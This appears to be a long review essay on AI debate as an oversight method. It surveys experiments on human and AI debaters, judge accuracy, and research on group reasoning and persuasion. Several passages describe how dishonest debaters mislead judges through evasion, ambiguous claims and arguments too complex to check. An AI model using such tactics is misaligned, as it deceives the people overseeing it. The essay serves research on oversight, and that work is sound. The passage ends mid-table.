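Sevier describes a 1959 Michigan case in which Mary Churukian drove across a junction on a misty night and collided with another car. Under friendly questioning, she said she had seen some lights and thought she had "plenty of time" to get through. The opposing lawyer asked how fast she was going, and suggested 5, 10 or 15 miles an hour. Unlike "plenty of time", a speed can be compared with the width of the road and the distance of the other car.

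### Debaters who wouldn't be pinned down

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI researchers held debates in which people stood in for advanced AI models. The researchers had great trouble getting straight answers from the debaters. *Writeup*, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues published in 2020 before the report on obfuscated arguments, describes these debates. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. A typical puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

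At first the debaters wrote more or less what they liked in short messages. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what varying density meant, then asked the honest side a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges found it hard to remember which objections the debaters had dealt with. The debates still didn't work reliably when the team brought in very able judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

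The team rewrote the rules so that evasion would be harder:

- **Separate claims.** Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, as two to four short claims, and then list objections to each other's. Each claim is now a separate item that the opponent can point to, so a debater can't bury a weak one in a long speech.
- **Concede or challenge.** A debater must either concede an objection, in which case it becomes part of that debater's own argument, or challenge it. This is close to a commitment store. Ignoring the objection is no longer an option.
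- **One dispute at a time.** The next round concerns a single challenged objection, and so on down to a very narrow claim. The judge decides the whole debate on that last round, so a debater who has no answer there can't fall back on a stronger point made earlier.

The narrower rounds created a new problem, because debaters had only 250 characters for an argument and could exploit any ambiguity in it. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub would overflow only if the total displacement of the ice and air increased, which it doesn't. The debater could claim to have meant the ice alone if the opponent disputed the increase, or the ice and air together if the opponent disputed the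 spill.

Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from when they wrote the claim, before they knew which part of it would be attacked. If the copy says that displacement means the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the step from there to the overflow. If the copy says it means the ice and air together, the honest debater can point out that the air escapes instead of sinking. If copies of the opponent give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Refusing to answer doesn't help the opponent much either, because the judge can see the refusal when the opponent later tries to use the claim.

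Developers can copy an AI model but not a person, so the researchers suggested two substitutes for human debaters. The first was to go back to the earlier round and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which depends on both sides acting in good faith. The second, which they hadn't tried, used teams of two, with one partner waiting outside the room to answer from the earlier point in the debate.

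All of these changes make debaters more answerable, but the designers wanted them in order to get correct verdicts. Their goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so catching the other in a lie would decide the debate. They proved that, in theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. In practice, they reported only that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples. They also worried that if judges rewarded only complete honesty, training would not reward a model for becoming somewhat less dishonest.

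The two aims could therefore support each other. A rule that forces a debater to settle on one meaning helps the judge reach a verdict and gives later readers a claim worth checking. But if the designers found a format that produced correct verdicts without explicit commitments, a team interested only in accuracy would have no reason to keep requiring them.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

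A debater's stated reason may have nothing to do with why they hold a view. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whom Lambek quotes, thought a debater's strength lay in "defending a preconception come what may". Assigned sides make this worse, because a model told to defend a wrong answer starts with the conclusion, and its whole case is a rationalisation of it.

The best reply is that a reason can be tested whatever the motive behind it. The quarry's lorries weigh 36 tonnes whether the engineer who says otherwise is mistaken, loyal to her employer or paid to say it. A commitment store records what people have said, so it works just as well when speakers don't believe what they say. Having to argue in public also limits which motives a speaker can act on. If the engineer favours the design because her brother's firm would build the bridge, she can't offer that to the judge as a reason. She has to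 find a reason that also counts for the town, and she may not find one.

This is a good answer when the town is deciding whether to accept a particular design, but a much weaker one when people want to know how the engineer will behave next time. If the load figure played no part in her decision, examining it won't tell them which designs she will support next year. The same goes for a model whose published argument doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Experiments are needed to test whether people reason more carefully because they expect to have to explain themselves.

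### When nobody can follow the record

A complete record can also be useless. The judges in the 2019 debates lost track of objections even though the messages were short, and the debaters couldn't always find the flaw in an argument. Beth Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Her argument for the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which a faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, other things being equal. When she played the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, because its conclusion seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the flaw. Under the rules, an argument was assumed to be correct if the opponent couldn't show what was wrong with it.

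Supporters of debate can answer that nobody needs to follow the whole record. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge focuses on one narrow claim and reads earlier rounds only for context. The judge doesn't see the cross-examination, only the answers a debater chooses to quote. A later reader may have a week to check one suspicious figure, while the judge had ten minutes for everything. But someone still has to know which claim to check, and nobody knew that in the pipes debate.

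A better answer is for the rules to treat an argument that nobody can follow as a failure to give a reason, so that the debater who made it loses. Li and colleagues' protocol does something similar when it lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Under either rule, some honest experts will lose when they are right. That is a serious problem for someone who wants correct verdicts, but it is easier to accept for someone who wants accountability, because an expert who can't give reasons that others can check hasn't accounted for an answer, even if it is right.

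## Whether argument changes people's minds, and in which direction

How well argument changes minds depends a good deal on what people are arguing about. Psychologists call a problem intellective if someone who knows the answer can prove it within an agreed system, such as logic or arithmetic, and judgmental if the answer depends on values or judgment and can't be proved. Researchers can check whether an argument moved people towards the truth when the problem is intellective, but when it is judgmental they can usually check only whether people changed their minds.

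### Four cards and a rule

The best-known intellective problem in this research is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to work out which cards you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

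| Card | What the other side could show | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An odd number would break the rule. | Yes |
| K | The rule says nothing about consonants, so no number could break it. | No |
| 4 | A vowel would fit the rule, and a consonant wouldn't break it. | No |
| 7 | A vowel would break the rule. | Yes |

People often choose E and 4, the cards that the rule seems to mention, and miss the 7.

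Moshman and Geil (1998) had students discuss the puzzle in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that between 70% and 80% solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Later experiments by other teams found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

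Part of the gain comes from putting several people together. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle alone, a group of five has a 41% chance of containing at least one solver. If two in ten can, the chance is 67%. So if anyone who saw the answer always convinced the rest, a pattern researchers call "truth wins", groups would do much better than individuals even if discussion produced no new ideas. But *Reasoning as a social competence* notes that groups can sometimes do better than any of their members, which means that some discussions lead to an answer nobody had at the start.

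### Were they persuaded by the argument or by the person?

A group could also do well by following whoever seems most certain, since people who are right tend to be more confident. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Other researchers found that the only person in a group with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it.

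Trouche and colleagues put the arguments on paper to separate the two influences. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

After answering each problem, the students read one written justification by an earlier participant. The researchers picked it at random from four of similar length, two for the right answer and two for the tempting one. None contained a phrase such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", and being written, they carried no tone of voice. Students with a wrong answer switched to the right one 45% of the time after reading an argument for it. No student with the right answer switched after reading an argument for the wrong one.

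A second experiment, with 215 people online, measured confidence directly. Participants answered a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. The puzzle is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Many people think there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Participants rated how sure they were of their answer and of their reason for it, and then read an argument against their answer. The least confident were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident.

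In two further experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, people worked alone, then in groups, then alone again on new problems with the same structure. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many of those who had been wrong then solved the new problems alone. This is good evidence that they had understood the argument, because merely giving in to a confident member would not have helped them solve the next problem.

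These results support the hope that a judge can recognise a good argument when someone else supplies it. But Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which argument was most likely to beat confidence, and students in the Paris experiment still kept more than half of their wrong answers after reading a short, correct proof. The arguments for wrong answers were honest mistakes that earlier participants had made when explaining their answers aloud. A debater with a strong incentive to win would presumably produce more convincing ones. Each student also read only one argument, so the experiment doesn't show how students respond when they read a good argument together with a skilful reply to it.

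People can learn from each other on problems like these even when their interests conflict. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced group discussion of the card puzzle with competitive auctions. Participants learned as much as they did in ordinary groups, and applied what they had learned to new problems. Part of the reason was feedback from their winnings and losses, which a judge doesn't get in a debate about a question nobody can check. Moshman reviewed the evidence on small groups, however, and found that they can also be less rational than their members. He thinks a good deal depends on whether people respect each other and each other's reasons.

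### A theory of why people reason better together

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves, persuade others, and assess the arguments that others use on them. Psychologists had generally assumed that it exists to help individuals correct their own beliefs. Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory is meant to explain why people who reason poorly alone can do well in a group. Mercier and Landemore, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), compare testing reasoning on isolated individuals to testing hands by asking people to walk on them.

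Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, distinguish producing an argument from evaluating one. A speaker already believes her conclusion and wants support for it, so confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence on one's own side, helps her. The same bias would be a serious defect in someone trying to find out what is true. A listener has a reason to test the argument because he wants to know whether to accept its conclusion.

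The theory predicts that a group with mixed opinions will do well, because each member argues one side to listeners who want to find fault with the argument. In a group that agrees from the start, everyone is biased in the same direction. Members add reasons for what they all believe and hear few objections, so they become more confident in it. A person thinking alone becomes more confident in the same way.

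An AI debate divides the work in much the same way. Each debater builds a one-sided case, and the judge evaluates both. If the theory is right, biased debaters needn't be a problem as long as the judge has no stake in either side. It is less clear that the debaters gain anything from each other. Mercier and Landemore count an exchange as deliberation only if each argument has a real chance of influencing the listener. Someone who uses an opponent's argument only to build a counterargument hasn't evaluated it. By that standard, two debaters with assigned sides aren't deliberating with each other.

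One criticism is that how well people reason doesn't show what reasoning evolved to do. Some philosophers accept that people reason best in groups but think reasoning evolved to improve knowledge, with group members sharing the work of finding arguments and catching mistakes. That account predicts the card results just as well. The two accounts differ over whether a speaker wants a convincing argument or, as these philosophers think, a correct one. In the card puzzle the correct argument is usually also the convincing one, so experiments with it can't easily tell the two accounts apart.

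### Politics, where nobody can prove the answer

One of the main reasons to worry about political discussion comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues that people who already lean the same way become more extreme in their view after talking to each other, which he calls the "law of group polarization." In a Colorado experiment, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Disagreement within the groups shrank, and the gap between the cities grew.

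Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied a much larger event. On one day in June 2010, people in 19 American cities met to discuss how to reduce the national debt. The organisers handed out shuffled table numbers at the door, so seating was random. The study covers 2,793 people at 339 tables, usually about ten to a table. They spent the day reading balanced briefing material and talking, with a trained moderator at every table to make sure everyone could speak. They gave their views on six policies, such as raising taxes on the rich and cutting defence spending, when they arrived and again before they left.

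Because the seating was random, the researchers could estimate how a table's mix of opinions affected the people sitting there. The more conservative the table, the more its members moved in a conservative direction, and likewise for liberal tables. Esterling and colleagues describe the effect as large, although they measure it on a statistical left-right scale with no everyday unit. Conservatives at conservative tables moved no further than the others there, whereas they would have moved further if like-minded people were driving each other to extremes. Among people who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to move towards spending cuts and conservatives towards taxing the rich. Data from a 2007 event on health care in California gave the same results.

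This is strong evidence that argument with strangers can change political opinions, since people filled in the final survey privately and had little reason to pretend. It is somewhat narrower evidence against polarisation than it sounds, because the test measures whether people become disproportionately extreme among their own side. If people move steadily towards the prevailing opinion at their table, a liberal at a mostly liberal table could still end up further left than a similar liberal at a mixed one.

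The seating plan doesn't show what changed people's minds, because nobody analysed what they said. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, analysed what people said in a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of the public discusses political issues and answers the same questions before and after. In January 2004, 284 Americans met online in small groups for five one-hour discussions of issues including the Iraq war and free trade. They could hear but not see each other. Westwood used the transcripts for 264 of them, and coders recorded who each remark was addressed to and how well the speaker justified it.

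Participants' opinions tended to shift toward the arguments addressed to them. On the four issues he could test, each additional justified argument a person received from a more liberal participant was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative participants were associated with shifts of 0.06 to 0.10 points in the conservative direction on three of the issues, with no clear effect on the fourth. Gains in factual knowledge didn't predict changes of opinion.

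Participants also justified their remarks better when they addressed someone in particular. About 75% of remarks to a named or clearly identified person had at least a reasonably developed justification, compared with 41% of remarks to the whole group. This gives some support to the idea that debate makes reasoning accountable, although people may address individuals when they already have something substantial to say.

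The average opinion across everyone in the poll shifted modestly, by at most 0.30 points on each of nine questions, and on three of them there was no statistically reliable shift. The typical participant gave the same answer before and after on about half the questions, a more extreme answer on 2.4 and one closer to the middle on 2.2, so there was no general drift towards extremes.

Westwood thinks the arguments caused the changes, but Esterling and colleagues point out that inferring this from transcripts is a problem because nobody assigns arguments at random. Others may address more arguments to a participant who sounds undecided, and she may have been about to change her mind anyway. The poll had a control group of 460 people who answered the questions without deliberating, but Westwood's models of who persuaded whom use only the people who deliberated.

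*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a more recent poll, in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing five major issues. The main comparison was with a control group that answered the same questions without attending, which helps rule out that week's news as the cause of any changes. The people who attended moved much closer together on policy and became less hostile to the other party.

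The polls and Sunstein's experiment are less contradictory than they look, because their conditions were so different. The Colorado groups were politically uniform by design, while those in the polls and the town meetings were mixed. The town meetings also had moderators, balanced briefings and a full day for one subject. Esterling and colleagues suspect that these arrangements explain why they didn't see polarisation, but every table had them, so the study can't show which mattered. Under Mercier and Sperber's theory, the mixture of opinions would matter most.

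None of these studies shows that people moved towards the truth. Groups can converge on a shared mistake, or drift apart while both move further from the best policy. Mercier and Landemore argue that political questions do have better and worse answers, even if nobody can be certain which is which, and suggest that measures such as the unemployment rate can sometimes help people judge a decision afterwards. None of these studies included such a check. It would be difficult for the national debt, since people disagree about who should bear the cost as well as about what would work.

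### What arguing does to the people who argue

Unlike the people in these groups, who were free to change their minds as they talked, competitive debaters have a side to defend, and defending it seems to change what they believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign experienced debaters at random to one side of a motion. Having to argue for a side made debaters more inclined to believe facts that supported it and more confident that it was the stronger side. These effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and when the researchers offered ten times as much money for accurate answers.

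The debaters were assigned sides at random, so this shift in their views can't have been a response to the merits. On the same motion, some persuaded themselves of one view and others of its opposite. Mill, who wanted to hear opinions from people who really held them, might have been surprised that debaters can come to partly believe a position they were assigned. If they do, how sincere they sound gives a judge little evidence that they are right.

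In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people had months to argue about their own opinions. They included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting near-term events. Participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes, wrote explanations, and had incentives both to persuade each other and to update their own forecasts. They exchanged thousands of forecasts and a huge amount of argument, but their views barely converged. They disagreed most about AI. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

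One group may have been right to stand firm, or both may have been wrong, and nobody will know for decades. Still, the result is a reason not to expect able, well-motivated people to agree just because they have heard each other out. The participants couldn't prove an answer, as someone can with the card puzzle, and they had no record of similar events to count. The organisers can still read the written explanations and see where the two sides disagree, whether or not anyone changed a forecast.

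People's goals in an argument also affect how they treat an opponent's reasons. In *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, Felton and Crowell (2022) set up online chats between pairs of people who disagreed about capital punishment. They told some pairs to persuade each other and others to reach consensus. Of the 157 pairs, 81 were first-year university students. The other 76 were pairs of law students or pairs of doctoral students in science, whom the researchers counted as experienced arguers.

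Novices who were trying to persuade brought up new claims more often than any other group, often instead of answering the point their partner had just made, so the chat turned into two separate speeches. Novices seeking consensus did this much less, as did experienced arguers under either instruction. The experienced pairs more often asked each other to explain a point, restated what their partner had said, and established what their partner was committed to before attacking it. These moves resemble the questioning that builds a commitment store.

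In one chat where the goal was consensus, a participant the researchers call Paul asked his partner, Carli, how certain DNA evidence is. She explained that one kind, mitochondrial DNA, is imprecise, and he conceded the point. In another chat, two experienced arguers were each trying to persuade the other, and one still twice adjusted her argument to account for a valid objection.

Seeking consensus has its own risks. Felton and Crowell cite research in which people seeking agreement accepted ideas without examining them, and another study in which people trying to persuade reasoned more critically. Their own experiment measured what people said, but not what they learned or whether they became more accurate. It also didn't assign experience at random, and people who choose law school may have argued differently before they arrived. The experiment does suggest that telling people to win needn't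 make them ignore each other, provided they know how to argue. But these pairs had no judge and no prize, and a debater who loses something with every concession has much less reason to behave like Paul.

### Attention, trust and engagement

In *Can arguments change minds?*, the philosopher Dutilh Novaes argues that people who share Mill's optimism focus too much on how good an argument is. An argument's quality matters only at the third stage, when someone engages with its content. Before that, the argument has to reach them and hold their attention despite competing demands. They then have to decide that its source is worth listening to, which depends on whether the source seems competent and well-meaning. The argument won't change their mind if any stage fails, and it may not even if all three succeed.

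She illustrates this with two people who left extremist movements. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which is notorious for picketing funerals with homophobic signs. She met people with other views at her state school but kept her beliefs. She began to doubt them after she joined Twitter in 2009 and had long arguments with people she came to like, including a web designer in Jerusalem who challenged her reading of the Bible. She left the church in 2012.

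Derek Black, the child of a prominent white supremacist, went to college in Florida and was ostracised when other students found out. A few Jewish students invited Black to their Shabbat dinners, where some of the guests argued with Black over a year or two. Black would cite a dozen studies as evidence of racial differences in IQ. The guests would answer with 150 newer and better ones and explain the statistics, and Black would drop that claim and move on to the next.

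In both cases the arguments seem to have mattered only once they came from people the listener had learned to respect. Dutilh Novaes relies on the two converts' own accounts, and warns that people often don't know what changed their minds. She also stresses that the same process can lead people into error, because someone who trusts a conspiracy theorist will listen to his arguments too. She thinks group discussion tends to lead to the truth on intellective problems, but says there is no conclusive evidence that it does so on judgmental ones, which people meet more often.

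An AI debate supplies some of these conditions by design. It largely ensures the judge's attention, since the judge's task is to read what the debaters write, and Irving and colleagues' game narrows the dispute to one line of argument, which leaves less to follow. Human attention is still limited, and judges in the 2019 debates lost track of objections.

Trust is harder to supply because the judge doesn't choose the debaters and has no history with them. When experimenters have assigned one debater a wrong answer, the judge can't sensibly trust both. The format is meant to make trust unnecessary by giving the judge things to check, such as the quotations that the software marked as genuine in Michael and colleagues' experiment. This works for a quotation from a story, but much less well for a claim that only an expert could assess.

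The rules can also make debaters respond to each other's content, for example by requiring them to concede or challenge every objection. But the rules can't make the judge weigh that content, and the judge may reach a verdict on style alone. The students in Paris show that people can judge an argument on its merits when the problem is short and the proof fits in a sentence. Researchers have to test separately whether people can also do this when judging AI debates, where the arguments are longer and someone is trying to mislead them.

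For the wider public, an AI debate meets none of the three conditions. Few residents of the town with the unsafe bridge would read a transcript, and some might refuse to because they distrust the company that trained both debaters. Dutilh Novaes similarly describes people who reject vaccine research because they suspect that drug companies' interests lie behind it.

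## Whether debate helps a weaker judge reach the right answer

Since 2022, researchers have measured how often the judge of a debate gets the answer right when one debater argues for a false answer. The results depend heavily on what the judge lacks and on what researchers compare debate with.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the whole text, but the judge could not. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2022 study by Alicia Parrish and her colleagues found no significant benefit from debate when human debaters had only one or two turns each. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide how long to continue, and drew most of their debaters from New York University's debating team. In 2024, Akbir Khan and his colleagues used language models optimised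 to be persuasive as debaters. Quanta Magazine reported that AI judges in that experiment were right 76% of the time with a debate and 54% without one. Kenton and colleagues then extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images.

| Experiment | Debaters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | No significant gain in accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | Human judges scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy |
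| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Human judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Persuasive language models | AI judges scored 76% with debate and 54% without |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks, but clearly better than direct answering only where they couldn't see the source text |

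Debate helped judges when the debaters were human but not when they were GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human adviser defended the wrong answer and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, they were right only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's clumsy arguments for wrong answers showed judges that the answers were wrong. GPT-4 also debated poorly. It kept repeating quotations, and judges rated it well below the human debaters at answering its opponent.

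Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The judges' mistakes fit this. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a stronger debater might not miss. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a stronger adviser would presumably hide it better. But the scores with GPT-4 weren't statistically distinguishable from either of the scores with people, so the trend is still only a reasonable guess.

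### Missing evidence and missing ability

In an information gap, the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't. In a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better at working out what it means. If the judge in the bridge hearing has never seen the traffic survey, an engineer can close the gap by reading out the line about 36-tonne lorries. If the judge has the survey and the drawings but can't do the structural calculations, the engineer has to explain them, and her opponent can offer a wrong explanation that sounds just as good to the judge.

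Debate has helped much more when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In Kenton and colleagues' three tasks with a hidden article, judges did better with a debate than without one, though not as well as judges who could read the article. On the six tasks where the judge and the debaters saw the same material, debate gave a weaker judge at best a small advantage over answering alone. Debaters can also pick out evidence efficiently. In Michael and colleagues' debates, human debaters showed the judge only 3.5% of the story on average.

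Capability gaps matter more than information gaps for scalable oversight, because seeing more documents won't help a supervisor whose mathematics is too weak to judge the answer. Kenton and colleagues still had some reason for optimism, since stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts across a range of tasks. They also suspected that current models are poor judges because developers mostly train them to answer questions, so training a model to judge debates might help.

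### The dispute over consultancy

Debate has beaten consultancy more consistently than it has beaten direct answering, so the case for debate depends heavily on whether consultancy is a fair comparison. In consultancy, the adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. Real advisers may be much more reliable. If a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, someone who believes everything it says also gets 80 right. If a debate brought that person to 75, it would easily beat consultancy's 50%, but it would take more effort than believing the chatbot and give a worse result.

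Michael and colleagues used equal numbers of honest and dishonest advisers so that judges would start with even odds on the two answers, as they do in a debate. The even split also lets researchers study honest and dishonest advice equally well. Supervisors need to know what happens when an adviser tries to mislead them, even if this rarely happens.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposes a harder baseline for debate to beat, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If training rewards the adviser for convincing the judge, even a dishonest adviser will pick whichever answer is easier to defend, even if it would rather have people believe another.

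Suppose the best case for the true answer would convince a judge 70% of the time, and the best case for the false answer 40% of the time. If an adviser is assigned each side half the time, the judge accepts 70% of the true cases and rejects 60% of the false ones, and is therefore right 65% of the time. An adviser that is rewarded for convincing the judge, knows these odds and can choose its side will always defend the true answer, so a supervisor who adopts its choice will always be right. If the false answer is easier to defend, the adviser will always choose it, and the supervisor will always be wrong.

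Roger thinks that letting an adviser choose which side to argue could also sometimes beat debate. The adviser can work through a long calculation and then defend whatever answer it gives. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation honestly, since half the time the result will contradict that answer. He gave a 70% chance that advisers trained this way would beat debate on QuALITY.

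Khan, whose team ran the 2024 experiment with persuasive models, objected that nothing in consultancy makes the truth more convincing to a non-expert. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw them separately might accept both. In a debate, the judge has to compare them and can accept only one.

Kenton and colleagues' results give Khan some support. When the adviser could choose which answer to argue for, judges found it equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. When an opponent replied, judges became much better at rejecting the adviser's wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting its right ones. Debate is therefore most valuable when the adviser is often wrong, and with a very reliable adviser the small loss on right answers could outweigh the gain. These results don't directly test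 Roger's argument, which depends on training the adviser, because Kenton and colleagues used models without further training.

A test in which the adviser lies half the time also can't show whether people trust a model too much when it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 192 people, who answered hard two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. People who could chat with the model scored 69%, and people who also saw a short argument for each answer scored 73%. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. In the main study, 106 people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers tested only simple methods, and they caution that their results are weak evidence about longer debates.

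Whether debate beats an adviser who lies half the time matters most to people who fear that their adviser is deceiving them. Anyone deciding whether to use debate at all should compare it with trusting the best model available, which has been much harder to beat.

### Judges who already hold a view

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no opinion about the stories beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on it and half with sceptical views, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Judges gave an answer, went through three rounds with either one or two GPT-4o advisers,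 during which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

The debates helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group but too small to be statistically reliable for sceptics. Nearly all of the mainstream group's advantage came from fewer people switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Both formats corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions, but consultancy turned a right answer wrong in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

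The single adviser defended a falsehood half the time, which affects this result too. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser defended the truth and about 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. If they had reacted the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time, they would have scored about 70%, the same as after a debate, and a more reliable adviser would have led to a higher score than debate. The experiment shows that an opponent protects people from a misleading adviser, but not that they should prefer debate to an adviser with a good record. There was also something of an information gap, since GPT-4o had scientific sources and the judges didn't.

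Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). They recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could use what they had learned in an earlier one.

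Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance would produce. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, and the debate result comes from only one of them. The increase also slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Their accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only confused them into guessing, and it ended 7.6 percentage points above chance.

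Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made almost no difference.

In another condition, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s and then answer a question about an air accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards, close to the 57.6% that people scored on the statement they had read about. Because the two scores are so close, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions.

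The data don't establish this. The judges' score of 58.4% provides no statistical evidence that they did better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). The two scores are similar, but the uncertainty in the difference between them runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could have largely disappeared.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without instructions to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about the subject, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no clear difference to the other commercial models they tested.

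Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives a judge information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This would explain why people gained more than most of the models, which had probably been trained on the relevant facts and could already answer most of the questions. It also suggests that the human experiment involved a kind of information gap. The debaters had information about mirror life that the participants had never heard, even though no document was hidden from them.

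### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests the proposer-and-critic format with a judge model weaker than the proposer and critic. It also uses a fairer baseline, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. The critic is a second copy of the proposer and can agree or disagree with the answer, so neither model has to defend a claim it evaluates as false. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct.

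The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. In scoring the judges, the researchers gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

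| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% and 98% |
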